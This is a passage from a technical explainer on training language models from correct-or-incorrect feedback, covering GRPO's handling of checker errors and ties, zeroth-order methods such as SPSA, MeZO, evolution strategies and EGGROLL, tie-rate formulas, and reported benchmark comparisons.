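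A real network may be unable to represent that solution. Dymetman illustrates this with a tiny model that generates three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its last symbol equals its first, which makes 9 of the 27 sequences correct. The trained model chooses its last symbol based only on the middle one, so it can't copy the first. With β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, whereas the filtered model gives about half its probability to the other six correct sequences. With β = 0.1, the trained model put 97% on 000 alone.

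Reducing β made the collapse worse because it puts more weight on the pass rate, and the easiest way for this model to be right is to always write 000. Even a version that could represent the filtered model collapsed when training started with a very small β. Starting from the solution for a moderate β largely prevented this.

Dymetman proposes training the model π to match the filtered model f directly, by minimising KL(f ‖ π). With the arguments in this order, the loss heavily penalises π for giving a very low probability to any answer that f produces. Minimising it is equivalent to minimising cross-entropy on correct answers sampled from the original model, so it is the ideal form of training only on successful answers. Obtaining those answers again requires an original model that sometimes succeeds.

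This remedy can also leave accuracy low. In the three-symbol example, the best model by this measure was right only 39% of the time, barely more than the original 35%, while the collapsed model was almost always right. The example is extreme because the model can't represent the correctness rule. The α-divergences are a family of measures that lie between the two extremes, and Dymetman cites work by Kruszewski and colleagues in which moving along this family traded accuracy for variety.

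Another option is to strengthen the penalty only on easy questions. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* shows that maximising pass@k with a fixed penalty β has the same solution as maximising the ordinary pass rate with a penalty of

β / (k(1 − p)^(k−1)),

where p is the question's pass rate at the solution. For k = 4, the penalty is 250 times stronger than β at p = 0.9 and about a third of β at p = 0.1. The model therefore stays close to its original variety on questions it can already answer, and has more freedom to change on hard ones.

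### When the checker is wrong

Checker errors can create ties and also break them. If all eight answers to a question are right but use a notation the checker can't parse, the checker rejects all eight and the group ties at zero. Xin found that such errors cluster, with a correlation of 0.53 between errors on answers to the same question. Eight verdicts therefore carry about as much information about the checker's errors as 1.7 independent ones. Clustering was strong for fractions, square roots and intervals, and close to zero for unit labels and percent signs. Some of the clustering may reflect how hard each question is, which the study did not separate out. Errors probably explain few of the ties in that sample, since switching from the strictest of four checkers to the most lenient lowered the share of tied groups only from 67% to 65%.

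A single wrong verdict in a group that should have tied can do more damage. If all eight answers in a group are wrong and the checker accepts one, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of 2.65 and the others −0.38 each, so the model learns to repeat the mistake. A checker that independently accepts 1% of wrong answers would accept at least one in about 8% of all-wrong groups. Under a perfect checker, a question with a 1% pass rate produces mixed groups about as often, so with the faulty checker about half the apparent successes on such questions would be false.

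Lucky guesses have a similar effect even when the verdict is accurate. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, point out that a single correct answer in a group of sixteen gets an advantage of 3.87, whether the model reached it by reasoning or guessed. On a question with four options, sixteen random guesses would contain four correct answers on average. Their alternative gives every correct answer the same fixed advantage and scales the wrong answers' advantages so that the group's advantages sum to zero. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, it averaged 36.6% over eight mathematics tests, against 34.2% for GRPO, but did worse on MATH-500, where guessing rarely works (53.6% against 56.6%). The method still makes no update when every answer in a group is wrong.

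Dynamic sampling makes false acceptances more harmful. If a developer keeps retrying a question that the model can't solve, every group ties until the checker accepts a wrong answer, and that group is the first one training keeps. Limiting retries reduces this risk but also means giving up on some questions that the model could have solved.

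## Perturbing the weights and comparing scores

Policy gradients still need backpropagation through the model. A developer can avoid it by changing the weights at random, scoring the changed networks and moving towards the better ones. Such methods are called zeroth-order because they use only values of the loss, not its derivatives. On average, the updates follow the slope of the smoothed loss. But ties can also occur with these methods, when two different networks get the same score.

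### One step

The simplest version compares two networks per step:

1. Draw a random direction z, with one standard normal number for each weight.
2. Run the network with weights w + σz on a batch of examples, and record the loss L₊.
3. Run it with weights w − σz on the same batch, and record the loss L₋.
4. Compute g = (L₊ − L₋)/(2σ) and change the weights to w − η·g·z.

If the first network did better, g is negative and the weights move along z. If the second did better, they move the opposite way. The gradient estimate is

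ĝ = [L(w + σz) − L(w − σz)]/(2σ) · z.

James Spall proposed this approach in 1992 as simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA). It takes two runs regardless of the number of weights, whereas measuring each weight's slope separately would take two runs per weight. Spall's original formula used the reciprocals of the entries of z, so the entries can't be drawn from a normal distribution, because any close to zero would have very large reciprocals. If every entry is +1 or −1, the two formulas agree.

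The two networks form an antithetic pair. The score-function estimator gives L(w + σz)·z/σ for the draw z and −L(w − σz)·z/σ for −z. Their average is the SPSA formula, so SPSA is also an unbiased estimate of the smoothed loss's gradient. It needs no baseline, because anything the two losses have in common cancels.

In the three-input classifier example with w = 0.8 and σ = 0.2, a draw of z = 1.2 gives weights of 1.04 and 0.56, whose losses are 1/3 and 2/3. The estimate is −1.0, so w increases. A draw of −1.2 gives the same estimate. A draw of 0.5 gives weights of 0.9 and 0.7, which both have a loss of 2/3, so w doesn't change. About 68% of draws produce ties like this. All other draws give an estimate with the right sign, and the average estimate over all draws is −0.62, the slope of the smoothed loss.

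Both runs must use the same examples. Otherwise, the difference in loss may mostly reflect which batch was easier, as Shu and Zhu (2026) point out in *Compander-Aligned Query Geometry for Quantized Zeroth-Order Optimization*.

### Storing a seed instead of a direction

A direction has as many entries as the network has weights, so storing it would double the memory needed. Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, avoid this with MeZO, which stores only the seed of the random number generator. The same seed always produces the same numbers, so MeZO can regenerate the direction whenever it needs it:

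```
seed = new_seed()
weights += σ * noise(seed);      loss_plus  = loss(batch)
weights -= 2 * σ * noise(seed);  loss_minus = loss(batch)
weights += σ * noise(seed)       # back to the start
g = (loss_plus - loss_minus) / (2 * σ)
weights -= η * g * noise(seed)
```

Training then takes about as much memory as running the model. On one graphics processor with 80 GB of memory, Malladi and colleagues could train a 30-billion-parameter model with MeZO but only a 2.7-billion-parameter one with backpropagation and the Adam optimiser. Saving a training run requires storing only g for each step and one seed, which can generate the seeds for every step. For 20,000 steps on a 66-billion-parameter model, this takes less than 0.1 MB. Anyone with the original model can rebuild the trained one from these numbers, without the training data.

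Regenerating the noise takes time, though. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Universally Empowering Zeroth-Order Optimization via Adaptive Layer-wise Sampling*, found that generating perturbations and updating weights took about 46% of each MeZO step on a 6.7-billion-parameter model. They raised the speed from 4,501 to 7,728 tokens per second, with about the same accuracy, by perturbing only a few layers at a time and favouring those where perturbations change the loss most. Over eleven tasks, MeZO averaged 67.8 on this model, compared with 72.5 for fine-tuning with backpropagation. The loss in these tests had a gradient, so the main benefit of MeZO was the memory it saved.

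### Several directions per step

Evolution strategies (ES) average over several directions before moving. For a score R that training should increase, such as accuracy, Cho and Han write the estimate from N antithetic pairs as

ĝ = (1/(Nσ)) Σᵢ Aᵢzᵢ, where Aᵢ = R(w + σzᵢ) − R(w − σzᵢ).

With N = 1, this is SPSA without the 2 in the denominator, and halving the learning rate makes up the difference.

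If the score changes continuously with the weights, N hardly matters at a fixed total number of runs. Doubling N halves the number of steps, but Cho and Han show that doubling the learning rate as well keeps the total expected movement and its scatter the same, as long as the slope changes little along the way. Malladi and colleagues compared 1, 4 and 16 directions per step, with cross-entropy as the loss and a budget of 10,000 forward passes, and found no consistent benefit from using more directions. Accuracy was 89.6%, 89.5% and 90.4% on one task and 66.7%, 62.3% and 62.8% on another.

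Qiu and colleagues reported needing a population of about 30 with correct-or-incorrect rewards, whereas MeZO uses a single pair. Cho and Han attribute this large difference partly to ties.

### When both scores are equal

If L₊ and L₋ are equal, g is zero and the step has no effect. This almost never happens with a continuous loss. *On Adaptivity in Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) fine-tunes language models with a σ of 0.000001 and a single direction per batch of eight examples. If the score were the number of correct answers in the batch, a perturbation that small would hardly ever change it.

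Rounding the weights also causes ties, as it did in Le's test with 8-bit rounding. Le used MeZO's pairs to train a small classifier of 1,538 weights on top of the language model GPT-2. Le compared an 8-bit version, which rounded the classifier's weights to multiples of 0.01, with one that reduced each weight to its sign and one that used no rounding. The table shows how many pairs tied.

| σ | 8-bit weights | Signs only | No rounding |
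|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 99.5% | 56.7% | 1.6% |
| 0.001 | 0.04% | 0.27% | 0.04% |
| 0.02 | 0% | 0.02% | 0% |

Each figure comes from one run. The few ties without rounding are probably due to the limited precision of computer arithmetic.

A σ of 0.001 is enough to avoid almost all ties, but it wasn't the best choice for training. When Le tuned MeZO on the 8-bit version, the best σ was 1.0, a hundred times the spacing of the rounding grid. On the sign-only version, the tuned MeZO run stayed near chance.

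If the rounding grid is uneven, a single σ may not suit all the weights. Shu and Zhu study formats such as NF4, which stores each weight in four bits and puts its levels closer together where weights are common. Suppose a perturbation moves a weight by 0.1 in each direction. The two copies differ by about ten levels where the levels are 0.02 apart, but round to the same level about half the time where the levels are 0.4 apart. Rounding also changes the direction of the comparison, because the networks that ran no longer differ by exactly 2σz, but the update still moves the weights along z. Shu and Zhu instead move every weight up or down by exactly one level, so that rounding changes nothing. In their tests on 4-bit language models, this worked better than ordinary perturbations with the same number of runs.

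### How often batch accuracy ties

When the score is accuracy on a batch, ties occur even if the weights are not rounded, and Cho and Han derive how often. Suppose a batch has B questions, each of the two perturbed networks answers a question correctly with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between whether one network answers a question correctly and whether the other does.

1. For each question, let Y be the first network's verdict minus the second's. Y is 1 or −1 if exactly one network is right, and 0 otherwise.
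2. The average of Y is 0 and its variance is v = 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ). Since Y² is either 0 or 1, v is also the probability that the two networks' verdicts differ.
3. The scores tie if the sum of Y over the batch is 0. That sum has variance Bv.
4. For a large enough batch, the sum roughly follows a bell curve. It takes only whole-number values, so the probability of 0 is about the height of the curve at its centre, 1/√(2πBv).

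The tie probability is therefore

q ≈ 1/√(4πB·p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)).

Cho and Han tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using 200 pairs for each combination of model and batch size. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model with B = 16, they measured p = 0.466 and ρ = 0.424. The variance v is 2 × 0.466 × 0.534 × 0.576 = 0.287, so Bv = 4.59 and q = 1/√(2π × 4.59) = 0.186. The observed rate was 0.190. With only 200 pairs, the observed rate has a standard error of about 0.03, so the close match is partly luck. Across the twelve combinations, the average error was 0.020 and the largest was 0.037.

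In this example, the two networks' verdicts differ on 4.6 of the 16 questions on average, and fewer than 1% of pairs would agree on every question. In nearly all ties, the networks differ on some questions but get the same number right. A larger σ can therefore prevent only some ties. Even if it made the two networks' verdicts independent (ρ = 0) without hurting accuracy, 14% of pairs would still tie. A larger batch reduces ties more reliably, because quadrupling the number of questions halves the tie rate. For this model, the observed rate fell from 40% with 4 questions to 12.5% with 32.

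The formula fails when correct answers are very rare. At p = 0.001, with the same B and ρ, it gives an impossible probability of 2.9, while the true tie rate is about 98%. Cho and Han point out that ties also become almost certain if the model always gets some questions right and the others wrong, even if its average accuracy is moderate. They recommend measuring the tie rate directly before training, which requires 6,400 answers for 200 pairs and 16 questions.

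### How many directions are needed

If each pair ties with probability q, all N pairs in a step tie with probability qᴺ. To keep this below a chosen level δ, N must be at least

log δ / log q.

For q = 0.19 and δ = 0.05, this is 1.8, so two pairs are enough, and both would tie in about 3.6% of steps. None of Cho and Han's twelve combinations needed more than five pairs. At p = 0.001, the same calculation gives about 160 pairs, or more than 5,000 answers per step.

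This minimum matters less than it may seem. With raw score differences, a step in which every pair ties leaves the weights unchanged, and a fixed budget of pairs yields the same expected number of untied ones however the pairs are grouped into steps. Meeting the minimum also doesn't guarantee progress, because one untied pair gives only a very noisy estimate of the slope. Ties can't explain why runs with two pairs collapse at a tie rate of 0.19.

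### Dividing by the standard deviation

Many ES programs normalise the score differences by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation, as GRPO does with verdicts. Cho and Han found that this caused the collapse. With two pairs, the average is (A₁ + A₂)/2, so the centred differences are ±(A₁ − A₂)/2 and their standard deviation is |A₁ − A₂|/2. After division, one pair always gets +1 and the other −1, whatever the size of the original differences.

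Suppose the scores in one pair differ by one question out of 16 and the scores in the other pair tie. The raw differences are 0.0625 and 0, so the update is a small step along the first direction. Normalising changes the differences to +1 and −1. This makes the step along the first direction sixteen times larger, and the weights also move equally far against the second direction, about which the scores gave no information. If the differences were 5/16 and 4/16, both directions would be promising, but normalisation would still push the weights away from the second.

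With more pairs, normalisation keeps the relative sizes of the differences but still discards their overall scale. Differences of 0, 0, 0.01 and 0.02 give the same update as 0, 0, 1 and 2. Without normalisation, updates shrink as the differences do, which helps training converge.

Cho and Han trained models of 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters with two pairs per step, on GSM8K and on TREC, a task that sorts questions by topic. With normalisation, accuracy fell towards zero for all six combinations of model and task. When they used raw differences instead, accuracy improved in five cases and held steady in the sixth, the smallest model on GSM8K. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached about 55% on GSM8K.

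The learning rate was 0.001 in both versions. At the tie rate worked out above, a typical raw difference is about 0.13, so normalisation made the steps about seven times larger. A lower learning rate might have prevented some of the collapses, but it wouldn't restore the lost information about size. Cho and Han also suggest setting a minimum for the standard deviation, but haven't tested this.

Normalisation can work well when there are more scores to estimate the standard deviation from. *FZOO* (Dang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares several perturbed networks with the unperturbed one and divides the update by the standard deviation of their losses. It takes larger steps where the loss is flatter, and with continuous losses it usually needs far fewer forward passes than MeZO. *GRZO* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives each example in the batch its own direction and divides by the standard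 deviation across the examples. Training diverged with 4 examples and was unstable with 8, but ran smoothly with 16 or more. Tan, Zhao and colleagues calculate that, if the differences follow a bell curve, the typical error in the standard deviation is about 35% with 4 examples and 18% with 16.

Another common form of normalisation replaces each score with its rank, but ties can cause problems here too. In Le's comparison runs of OpenAI-ES, a well-known version of ES, the program ranked the networks by sorting them, even when their scores were equal. If every network ties, such a program still assigns them weights from −0.5 to 0.5 in an arbitrary order and takes a random step. Le's released code avoids this by giving tied networks the same average rank.

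### Accuracy and cross-entropy as training signals

In 2023, Malladi and colleagues tested how much performance MeZO loses when it trains on accuracy instead of cross-entropy. Four of the five tasks used RoBERTa-large, a language model with 350 million parameters: judging whether a film review is positive (SST-2), rating it on a five-point scale (SST-5), deciding how two sentences are logically related (SNLI), and classifying questions by type (TREC). In the fifth, SQuAD, a 13-billion-parameter model answers questions about a passage and is scored by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer.

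| Task | Before training | MeZO on cross-entropy | MeZO on accuracy or F1 | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 79.0 | 93.3 | 92.7 | 96% |
| SST-5 | 35.5 | 53.2 | 48.9 | 76% |
| SNLI | 50.2 | 83.0 | 82.7 | 99% |
| TREC | 32.0 | 94.3 | 68.6 | 59% |
| SQuAD | 46.2 | 84.7 | 78.5 | 84% |

Accuracy was nearly as good a signal as cross-entropy on SST-2 and SNLI, but much worse on TREC. Ties alone probably don't explain the gap. For the same batch size and correlation, the formula predicts that ties at the start of training would be only 7% more common on TREC than on SNLI, and most common on SST-2, where accuracy worked well. The correlations would have to differ a lot for ties to explain the gap.

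A more likely reason is how much the model's probabilities have to change before its answer does. Suppose a model on TREC, which has six categories, gives the correct category a probability of 10% and a wrong one 60%. Raising the correct category to 20% lowers the cross-entropy from 2.3 to 1.6, but the answer is still wrong, so the accuracy doesn't change. With two categories, a wrong answer becomes right as soon as the correct category passes 50%. The two tasks with the smallest gaps have two and three categories, while SST-5 has five. Those two tasks also started from higher accuracy, so these five results can't separate the two explanations.

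TREC also seems to be unusually sensitive to a worse gradient estimate. In a separate test with less data and a smaller budget, Malladi and colleagues replaced MeZO's usual estimate with a rescaled one and kept cross-entropy as the loss. Accuracy fell by 1.6 points on SST-2, 5.1 on SNLI and 22.7 on TREC.

The accuracy signal still raised the TREC score by 36.6 points, more than on any other task in the table. The gap between the two signals is large because cross-entropy raised the score by 62.3 points. Cho and Han's later runs with raw differences, which used only correct-or-incorrect rewards, also improved on TREC at all three model sizes.

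Better zeroth-order methods can also narrow the gap. Dang and colleagues repeated the SQuAD test with F1 as the training signal on five sizes of the same model family:

| Parameters | MeZO | FZOO |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 44.1 | 51.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 72.2 | 74.6 |
| 2.7 billion | 77.6 | 81.8 |
| 6.7 billion | 80.1 | 79.8 |
| 13 billion | 78.5 | 84.7 |

In the main FZOO tests, which didn't use F1 as the training signal, FZOO scored 84.8 with the largest model, so training on F1 barely lowered its score. MeZO's score of 78.5 is lower than its score with the model half that size, which suggests that the 2023 gap on SQuAD came partly from a poor training run. But F1 gives partial credit for an answer that shares some words with the correct one, so these results may not carry over to a checker that only marks answers right or wrong.

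## Weight perturbation in models with billions of parameters

MeZO can train models with tens of billions of weights, although classical theory predicts that methods using random directions slow down in proportion to the number of weights. The usual explanation is that after pretraining, only a few directions in weight space affect the loss much.

### One step on a quadratic

Suppose the loss is L(w) = ½‖w‖², half the sum of the squares of d weights. Its gradient is w, so one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 reaches the minimum. A step along a random direction z does far worse:

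1. On a quadratic, the difference between the two perturbed losses, divided by 2σ, is exactly w·z. The update is therefore w ← w − η(w·z)z.
2. The squared length of the new weights is ‖w‖² − 2η(w·z)² + η²(w·z)²‖z‖².
3. Over random directions, (w·z)² averages ‖w‖², and (w·z)²‖z‖² averages (d + 2)‖w‖². One step therefore multiplies the expected loss by 1 − 2η + (d + 2)η².
4. The best learning rate is 1/(d + 2), which gives a factor of 1 − 1/(d + 2).

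Halving the loss of a model with d weights takes about 0.7d steps, which is 700,000 steps for a million weights and 9 billion for 13 billion weights. A random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so nearly all of each step moves the weights sideways. The loss also curves upwards in those directions, so the learning rate has to be smaller.

### Effective rank

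Now suppose that only the first 100 weights affect the loss, so that L(w) = ½(w₁² + … + w₁₀₀²). The same calculation gives a factor of 1 − 2η + 102η², and halving the loss takes about 71 steps, however many other weights the model has. Those weights still move at random, but without changing the loss.

The effective rank generalises this count. It is the sum of the loss's curvatures in all directions divided by the largest curvature, which gives d in the first example and 100 in the second. Malladi and colleagues prove that for a suitably pretrained model, MeZO's speed depends on the local effective rank rather than the number of weights. Many weak curvatures can still raise the effective rank substantially. If 100 directions have curvature 1 and 13 billion have curvature 0.000001, the effective rank is 13,100.

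The number of training steps is consistent with a low effective rank. Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model for 100,000 steps with MeZO and 1,000 with backpropagation. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the figures were 20,000 and 625. MeZO therefore used 100 and 32 times as many steps, and both ratios are far smaller than the number of weights. But the researchers chose the step counts in advance, so the ratios don't measure how fast each method converges.

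Two other findings from the same paper support the same conclusion. MeZO converged at similar rates whether it trained all the weights or only a small set of added ones, which for a 66-billion-parameter model numbered 19 million or 6 million, depending on the kind of add-on. It also worked only with a suitable prompt, which makes the new task resemble the text prediction the model learned in pretraining.

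*Dominant-Layer ZO* (2026) tests whether the important directions are concentrated in one part of the network. It uses Countdown, a task in which a model must combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. An 8-billion-parameter model solved 29.15% of the problems before training and 58.70% after ES on all its weights. ES on layer 6 alone reached 52.35%, more than three-quarters of the gain, while two other layers, each trained alone, reached only 35.25% and 32.00%. These results cover one model and one task, and a single layer of a model this size still has well over 100 million weights.

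All this evidence is indirect because it comes from the results of training, not from measurements of the curvature. The theory also assumes that the loss has curvature, but accuracy is flat between its jumps. For correct-or-incorrect feedback, the argument can therefore apply only to the smoothed loss, and the effective rank then depends on the perturbation size as well as on the model.

### Thirty copies on the Countdown task

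*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used ES to train every weight of language models with up to 14 billion parameters. On Countdown, each update compared 30 perturbed copies of the model, with σ = 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.0005. Each copy always chose the most probable next token, so differences in the copies' scores came only from their weights. The method subtracted the mean from the scores and divided them by their standard deviation. It did not use antithetic pairs.

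A typical Countdown problem asks for 950 from the numbers 100, 50, 6 and 3, and 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 is a correct answer. Qiu and colleagues trained on 200 problems and tested on 2,000 others. ES and the policy-gradient methods had the same total number of scored answers. The latest version of the paper gives results for two GRPO programs:

| Model | Before training | GRPO, program A | GRPO, program B | Dr. GRPO, program B | ES |
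|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.1% | 0.5% | 13.0% | 13.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.7% | 14.8% | 27.8% | 31.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10.0% | 32.5% | 37.8% | 43.8% | 60.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2% | 52.8% | 57.0% | 57.5% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4% | 13.0% | 14.9% | 13.9% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1% | 51.3% | 46.9% | 50.2% | 61.2% |

ES won every comparison using one group of settings for all models, while settings for the policy-gradient runs were chosen with a small search. The size of its lead depends heavily on the program it is compared with. For the 3-billion-parameter model, ES leads GRPO in program A by 28 points and Dr. GRPO in program B by 17. For the smallest model, changing the GRPO program affects the result far more than changing from GRPO to ES.

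The reward gave 1.0 for a correct answer and another 0.1 for an answer in the required format. The format score could help a model that initially solves almost no problems. At a 0.1% success rate, a copy has about an 82% chance of getting none of 200 problems right, so without the format score most copies would tie at zero.

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the comparison with the ES code from the original study and a widely used GRPO library. They tested two small models on Countdown and three sets of mathematics problems. GRPO came out ahead in seven of eight comparisons, in most cases by about 3 or 4 points. The two studies share two models on Countdown:

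| Model and method | Qiu and colleagues | Abdi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, ES | 37.3% | 53.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, best GRPO run | 27.8% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, ES | 16.8% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, best GRPO run | 14.9% | 37.6% |

The GRPO scores more than doubled between the studies. ES also improved a lot for the Qwen model, and Abdi and colleagues report that a different number format and the model's own chat template helped. Their reported scores are the best reached on validation problems during training, which can inflate the results for both methods. Differences in set-up therefore affected the results more than the choice of method did. The results don't support the original claim that ES is clearly better on Countdown, but they do support the more important claim that ES with 30 copies comes close to GRPO. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) also reports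 similar accuracy for the two methods.

Qiu and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with ES, and it scored about as well as published models trained with PPO, GRPO and Dr. GRPO. On Sudoku, ES raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score from 2.5% to 69.5%. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, it raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score from 0.2% to 29.5%. They did not compare ES with policy-gradient methods on these two puzzle tests.

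### How so few copies can be enough

Earlier ES studies used 10,000 or more copies for networks with a few million weights at most, and Qiu and colleagues call their result counterintuitive. The averages in the quadratic example imply that a gradient estimate from N random directions has an expected squared error of (d + 1)/N times the squared length of the gradient. With 3 billion weights and 30 directions, the error is about 10,000 times as long as the gradient. But if only 100 directions affect the score, the part of the error in those directions is about 1.8 times as long as the gradient, and training can make progress with an estimate that noisy.

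Slightly better weights are also easy to find near a pretrained model. Where the smoothed score is nearly linear in the weights, a random perturbation changes it by about σ times the length of the gradient times a standard normal number, regardless of the number of weights. Half of all perturbations therefore improve the score, but large improvements are rare. Measured in units of σ times the gradient length, the best of 30 perturbed copies gains about 2.0 on average and the best of 1,000 about 3.2, so the returns from drawing more copies diminish quickly. ES gets further because it takes hundreds of small steps. This calculation applies only near the starting weights, so it can't rule out that large perturbations sometimes reach much better models.

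The perturbations must be large enough to change some verdicts. A perturbation moves the weights a total distance of about σ√d, or 55 for σ = 0.001 and 3 billion weights. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) prove that if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d as models grow, the average ES update approaches the ordinary gradient at the current weights. The theorem assumes that the score is smooth in a region of fixed size around the current weights, though it can jump elsewhere.

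A plateau meets this condition, and its gradient is zero. Under this rule, σ√d shrinks towards zero, so almost no perturbed copy would leave the plateau, and the ES update would vanish. ES with correct-or-incorrect feedback therefore needs a larger σ than the one that makes it approximate gradient descent.

### EGGROLL's low-rank perturbations

Ordinary ES is slow on graphics processors because every copy has its own version of every weight. The processor has to generate or load a whole matrix of numbers and then uses each number only once. EGGROLL, the method that Sarkar and colleagues introduce, builds each perturbation from two thin matrices:

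E = ABᵀ/√r,

where the weight matrix W has m rows and n columns, A is m × r, B is n × r, and the rank r is often just 1. For a 1000 × 1000 matrix at rank one, this takes 2,000 random numbers instead of a million.

The saving also applies to running the copies. For an input x,

(W + σE)x = Wx + (σ/√r) · A(Bᵀx).

The processor can multiply many inputs by the shared matrix W in one efficient operation. At rank one, each copy then needs only about 2,000 extra multiplications, compared with a million for Wx. Sarkar and colleagues report that the method reaches up to 91% of the speed of running the model without training, and is a hundred times faster than ordinary ES for large models with many copies. The update can still have high rank, because it sums a different rank-one matrix from each copy.

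EGGROLL did better than GRPO at training RWKV-7, a recurrent language model whose memory use doesn't grow with the length of its answer. On Countdown, with the same hardware and time, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 35% with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO. EGGROLL also did better on GSM8K, with a 7-billion-parameter model. Using RWKV-7 helps EGGROLL because the memory that a transformer would need for long answers can hold more perturbed copies of the model instead. On Qwen transformers, the two methods performed about equally.

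EGGROLL scores each copy much as GRPO computes an advantage. For each question, it subtracts the average verdict of all the copies from the copy's own verdict, then averages these differences over the questions. A question that every copy gets right, or every copy gets wrong, therefore contributes nothing to the scores.

### Integer and spiking networks

Since ES only runs the network forwards, it can train networks whose weights are integers. Sarkar and colleagues trained a small recurrent language model from scratch in which every weight is an 8-bit integer. It has no activation functions, and its only nonlinearity comes from clipping values outside the 8-bit range. With 1,048,576 copies per update, it reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte of text. A transformer of the same depth and width, trained with backpropagation in ordinary arithmetic, reached 3.58.

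This shows that the method works without any gradient through the weights, but not that it is competitive. The run took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the transformer's, and the transformer was trained with plain gradient descent instead of the stronger optimisers that developers normally use. A population of two, as in MeZO, did much worse than larger ones. That fits the idea that pretraining produces the low effective rank, so training from scratch can't rely on it.

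In *Gradient-Free Training of Spiking Neural Networks via Low-Rank Evolution Strategies*, Patankar and Gowda (2026) used EGGROLL to train a spiking network with 64 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits recorded by a camera that reports changes in brightness.

| Method | Test accuracy | Seconds per generation |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate gradients | 94.0% | 31.7 |
| Full-rank ES | 76.2% | 13.0 |
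| EGGROLL, rank 1 | 78.8% | 3.4 |
| EGGROLL, rank 4 | 79.2% | 5.8 |

Patankar and Gowda attribute the 15-point gap to their computing budget, which allowed only 100 generations of ES. Part of EGGROLL's speed advantage comes from running all the copies at once, while their full-rank program ran them one after another. Ranks 2 and 8 averaged only about 72% because some of their three runs went badly, so the table isn't good evidence that rank 4 is best.

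Both experiments had step functions inside the network but used cross-entropy as the score. If only a checker could score a spiking network, tied scores would occur again.

### What rank one gives up

A rank-one perturbation of a 1000 × 1000 matrix has only 2,000 independent numbers, so one might expect a much noisier estimate. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, show that the extra noise is tiny for large matrices. If the score is locally a straight line, the expected squared error from N directions is κ/N times the squared length of the gradient, where

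κ = mn + 1 + 2(m + n + 1)/r.

Restricting the noise to rank one increases κ only slightly for a large matrix, because full-rank noise is already so inefficient there. For a 1000 × 1000 matrix, full-rank noise gives κ = 1,000,001, and the restriction adds 2 × 2,001 = 4,002, an increase of 0.4%. The increase is about 0.1% for a 4096 × 4096 matrix, but 42% for a 10 × 10 matrix.

Low rank also introduces a bias. EGGROLL multiplies each perturbation by its score, which is the right rule for Gaussian noise, but the entries of a rank-one matrix are products of Gaussian numbers. Kaya and Hashemi work out the effect by splitting the score into waves, as in Fourier analysis. Each wave has a direction, which is itself a matrix. The average update shrinks the part of that matrix with singular value s by a factor of

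1/(1 + σ²s²/r).

At rank one, the factor is 0.99 when σs = 0.1 and 0.5 when σs = 1. Because the parts shrink by different amounts, the update can point in a different direction from the gradient of the smoothed score, and it may not be the gradient of any function.

Kaya and Hashemi give an example with a 2 × 2 weight matrix where this bias ruins training. The weights start at a strict local maximum of both the score and its smoothed version, but the average rank-one update moves them away from it in one direction. With rank two, the weights return to the maximum. The example needs a large σ and a score that oscillates. The bias is zero for any quadratic score, and for smooth scores it shrinks in proportion to σ²/r.

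A score computed from correct-or-incorrect verdicts has jumps, so neither of these guarantees applies to it directly, though averaging over many questions brings it closer to a smooth curve. In practice the bias seems to be small. Kaya and Hashemi tried to correct for it in language models and found that the correction didn't help enough to justify using it.

Replacing the antithetic pairs helped much more. EGGROLL normally runs one such pair for each direction. LOO-ROLL instead runs one copy per direction and subtracts the average score of the other copies from each copy's score, like the leave-one-out baseline for sampled answers. The same number of runs then covers twice as many directions, which halves the squared error. With equal training time, LOO-ROLL beat EGGROLL by 2.9, 14.1 and 7.9 points on GSM8K for models with 1.7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Across 14 settings, LOO-ROLL was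 significantly better in 11, or nine after correcting for the number of tests, and no significant difference favoured EGGROLL.

### Samples, memory and long answers

Comparisons with policy gradients depend on what the researcher holds equal. Qiu and colleagues held the number of scored answers equal, whereas Sarkar and colleagues held hardware and time equal. In the Countdown run on RWKV-7, EGGROLL made 618 updates with 1,024 answers generated in parallel, while GRPO made 915 updates with 64. If each update used one such batch, EGGROLL used about 11 times as many answers as GRPO. On GSM8K, the same calculation gives about 24 times as many. The extra answers are worthwhile when a script can check them with little computation, but not when each verdict needs a slow simulation or a person.

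ES needs much less memory than backpropagation. Malladi and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning of a 13-billion-parameter model takes 12 times as much memory as running it, and that training only a small set of added weights still takes 6 times as much. Machines that share an ES run need to exchange only random seeds and scores, whereas with backpropagation they must exchange gradients.

The memory saving makes some training runs possible. Sarkar and colleagues didn't have enough memory on their hardware to train a 14-billion-parameter model using GRPO with the Adam optimiser. Training it with EGGROLL for 12 hours on 32 GPUs raised its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 13% to 30%, and on AIME 2025 from 7% to 33%. Its score on HMMT, another competition, rose only from 11% to 13%.

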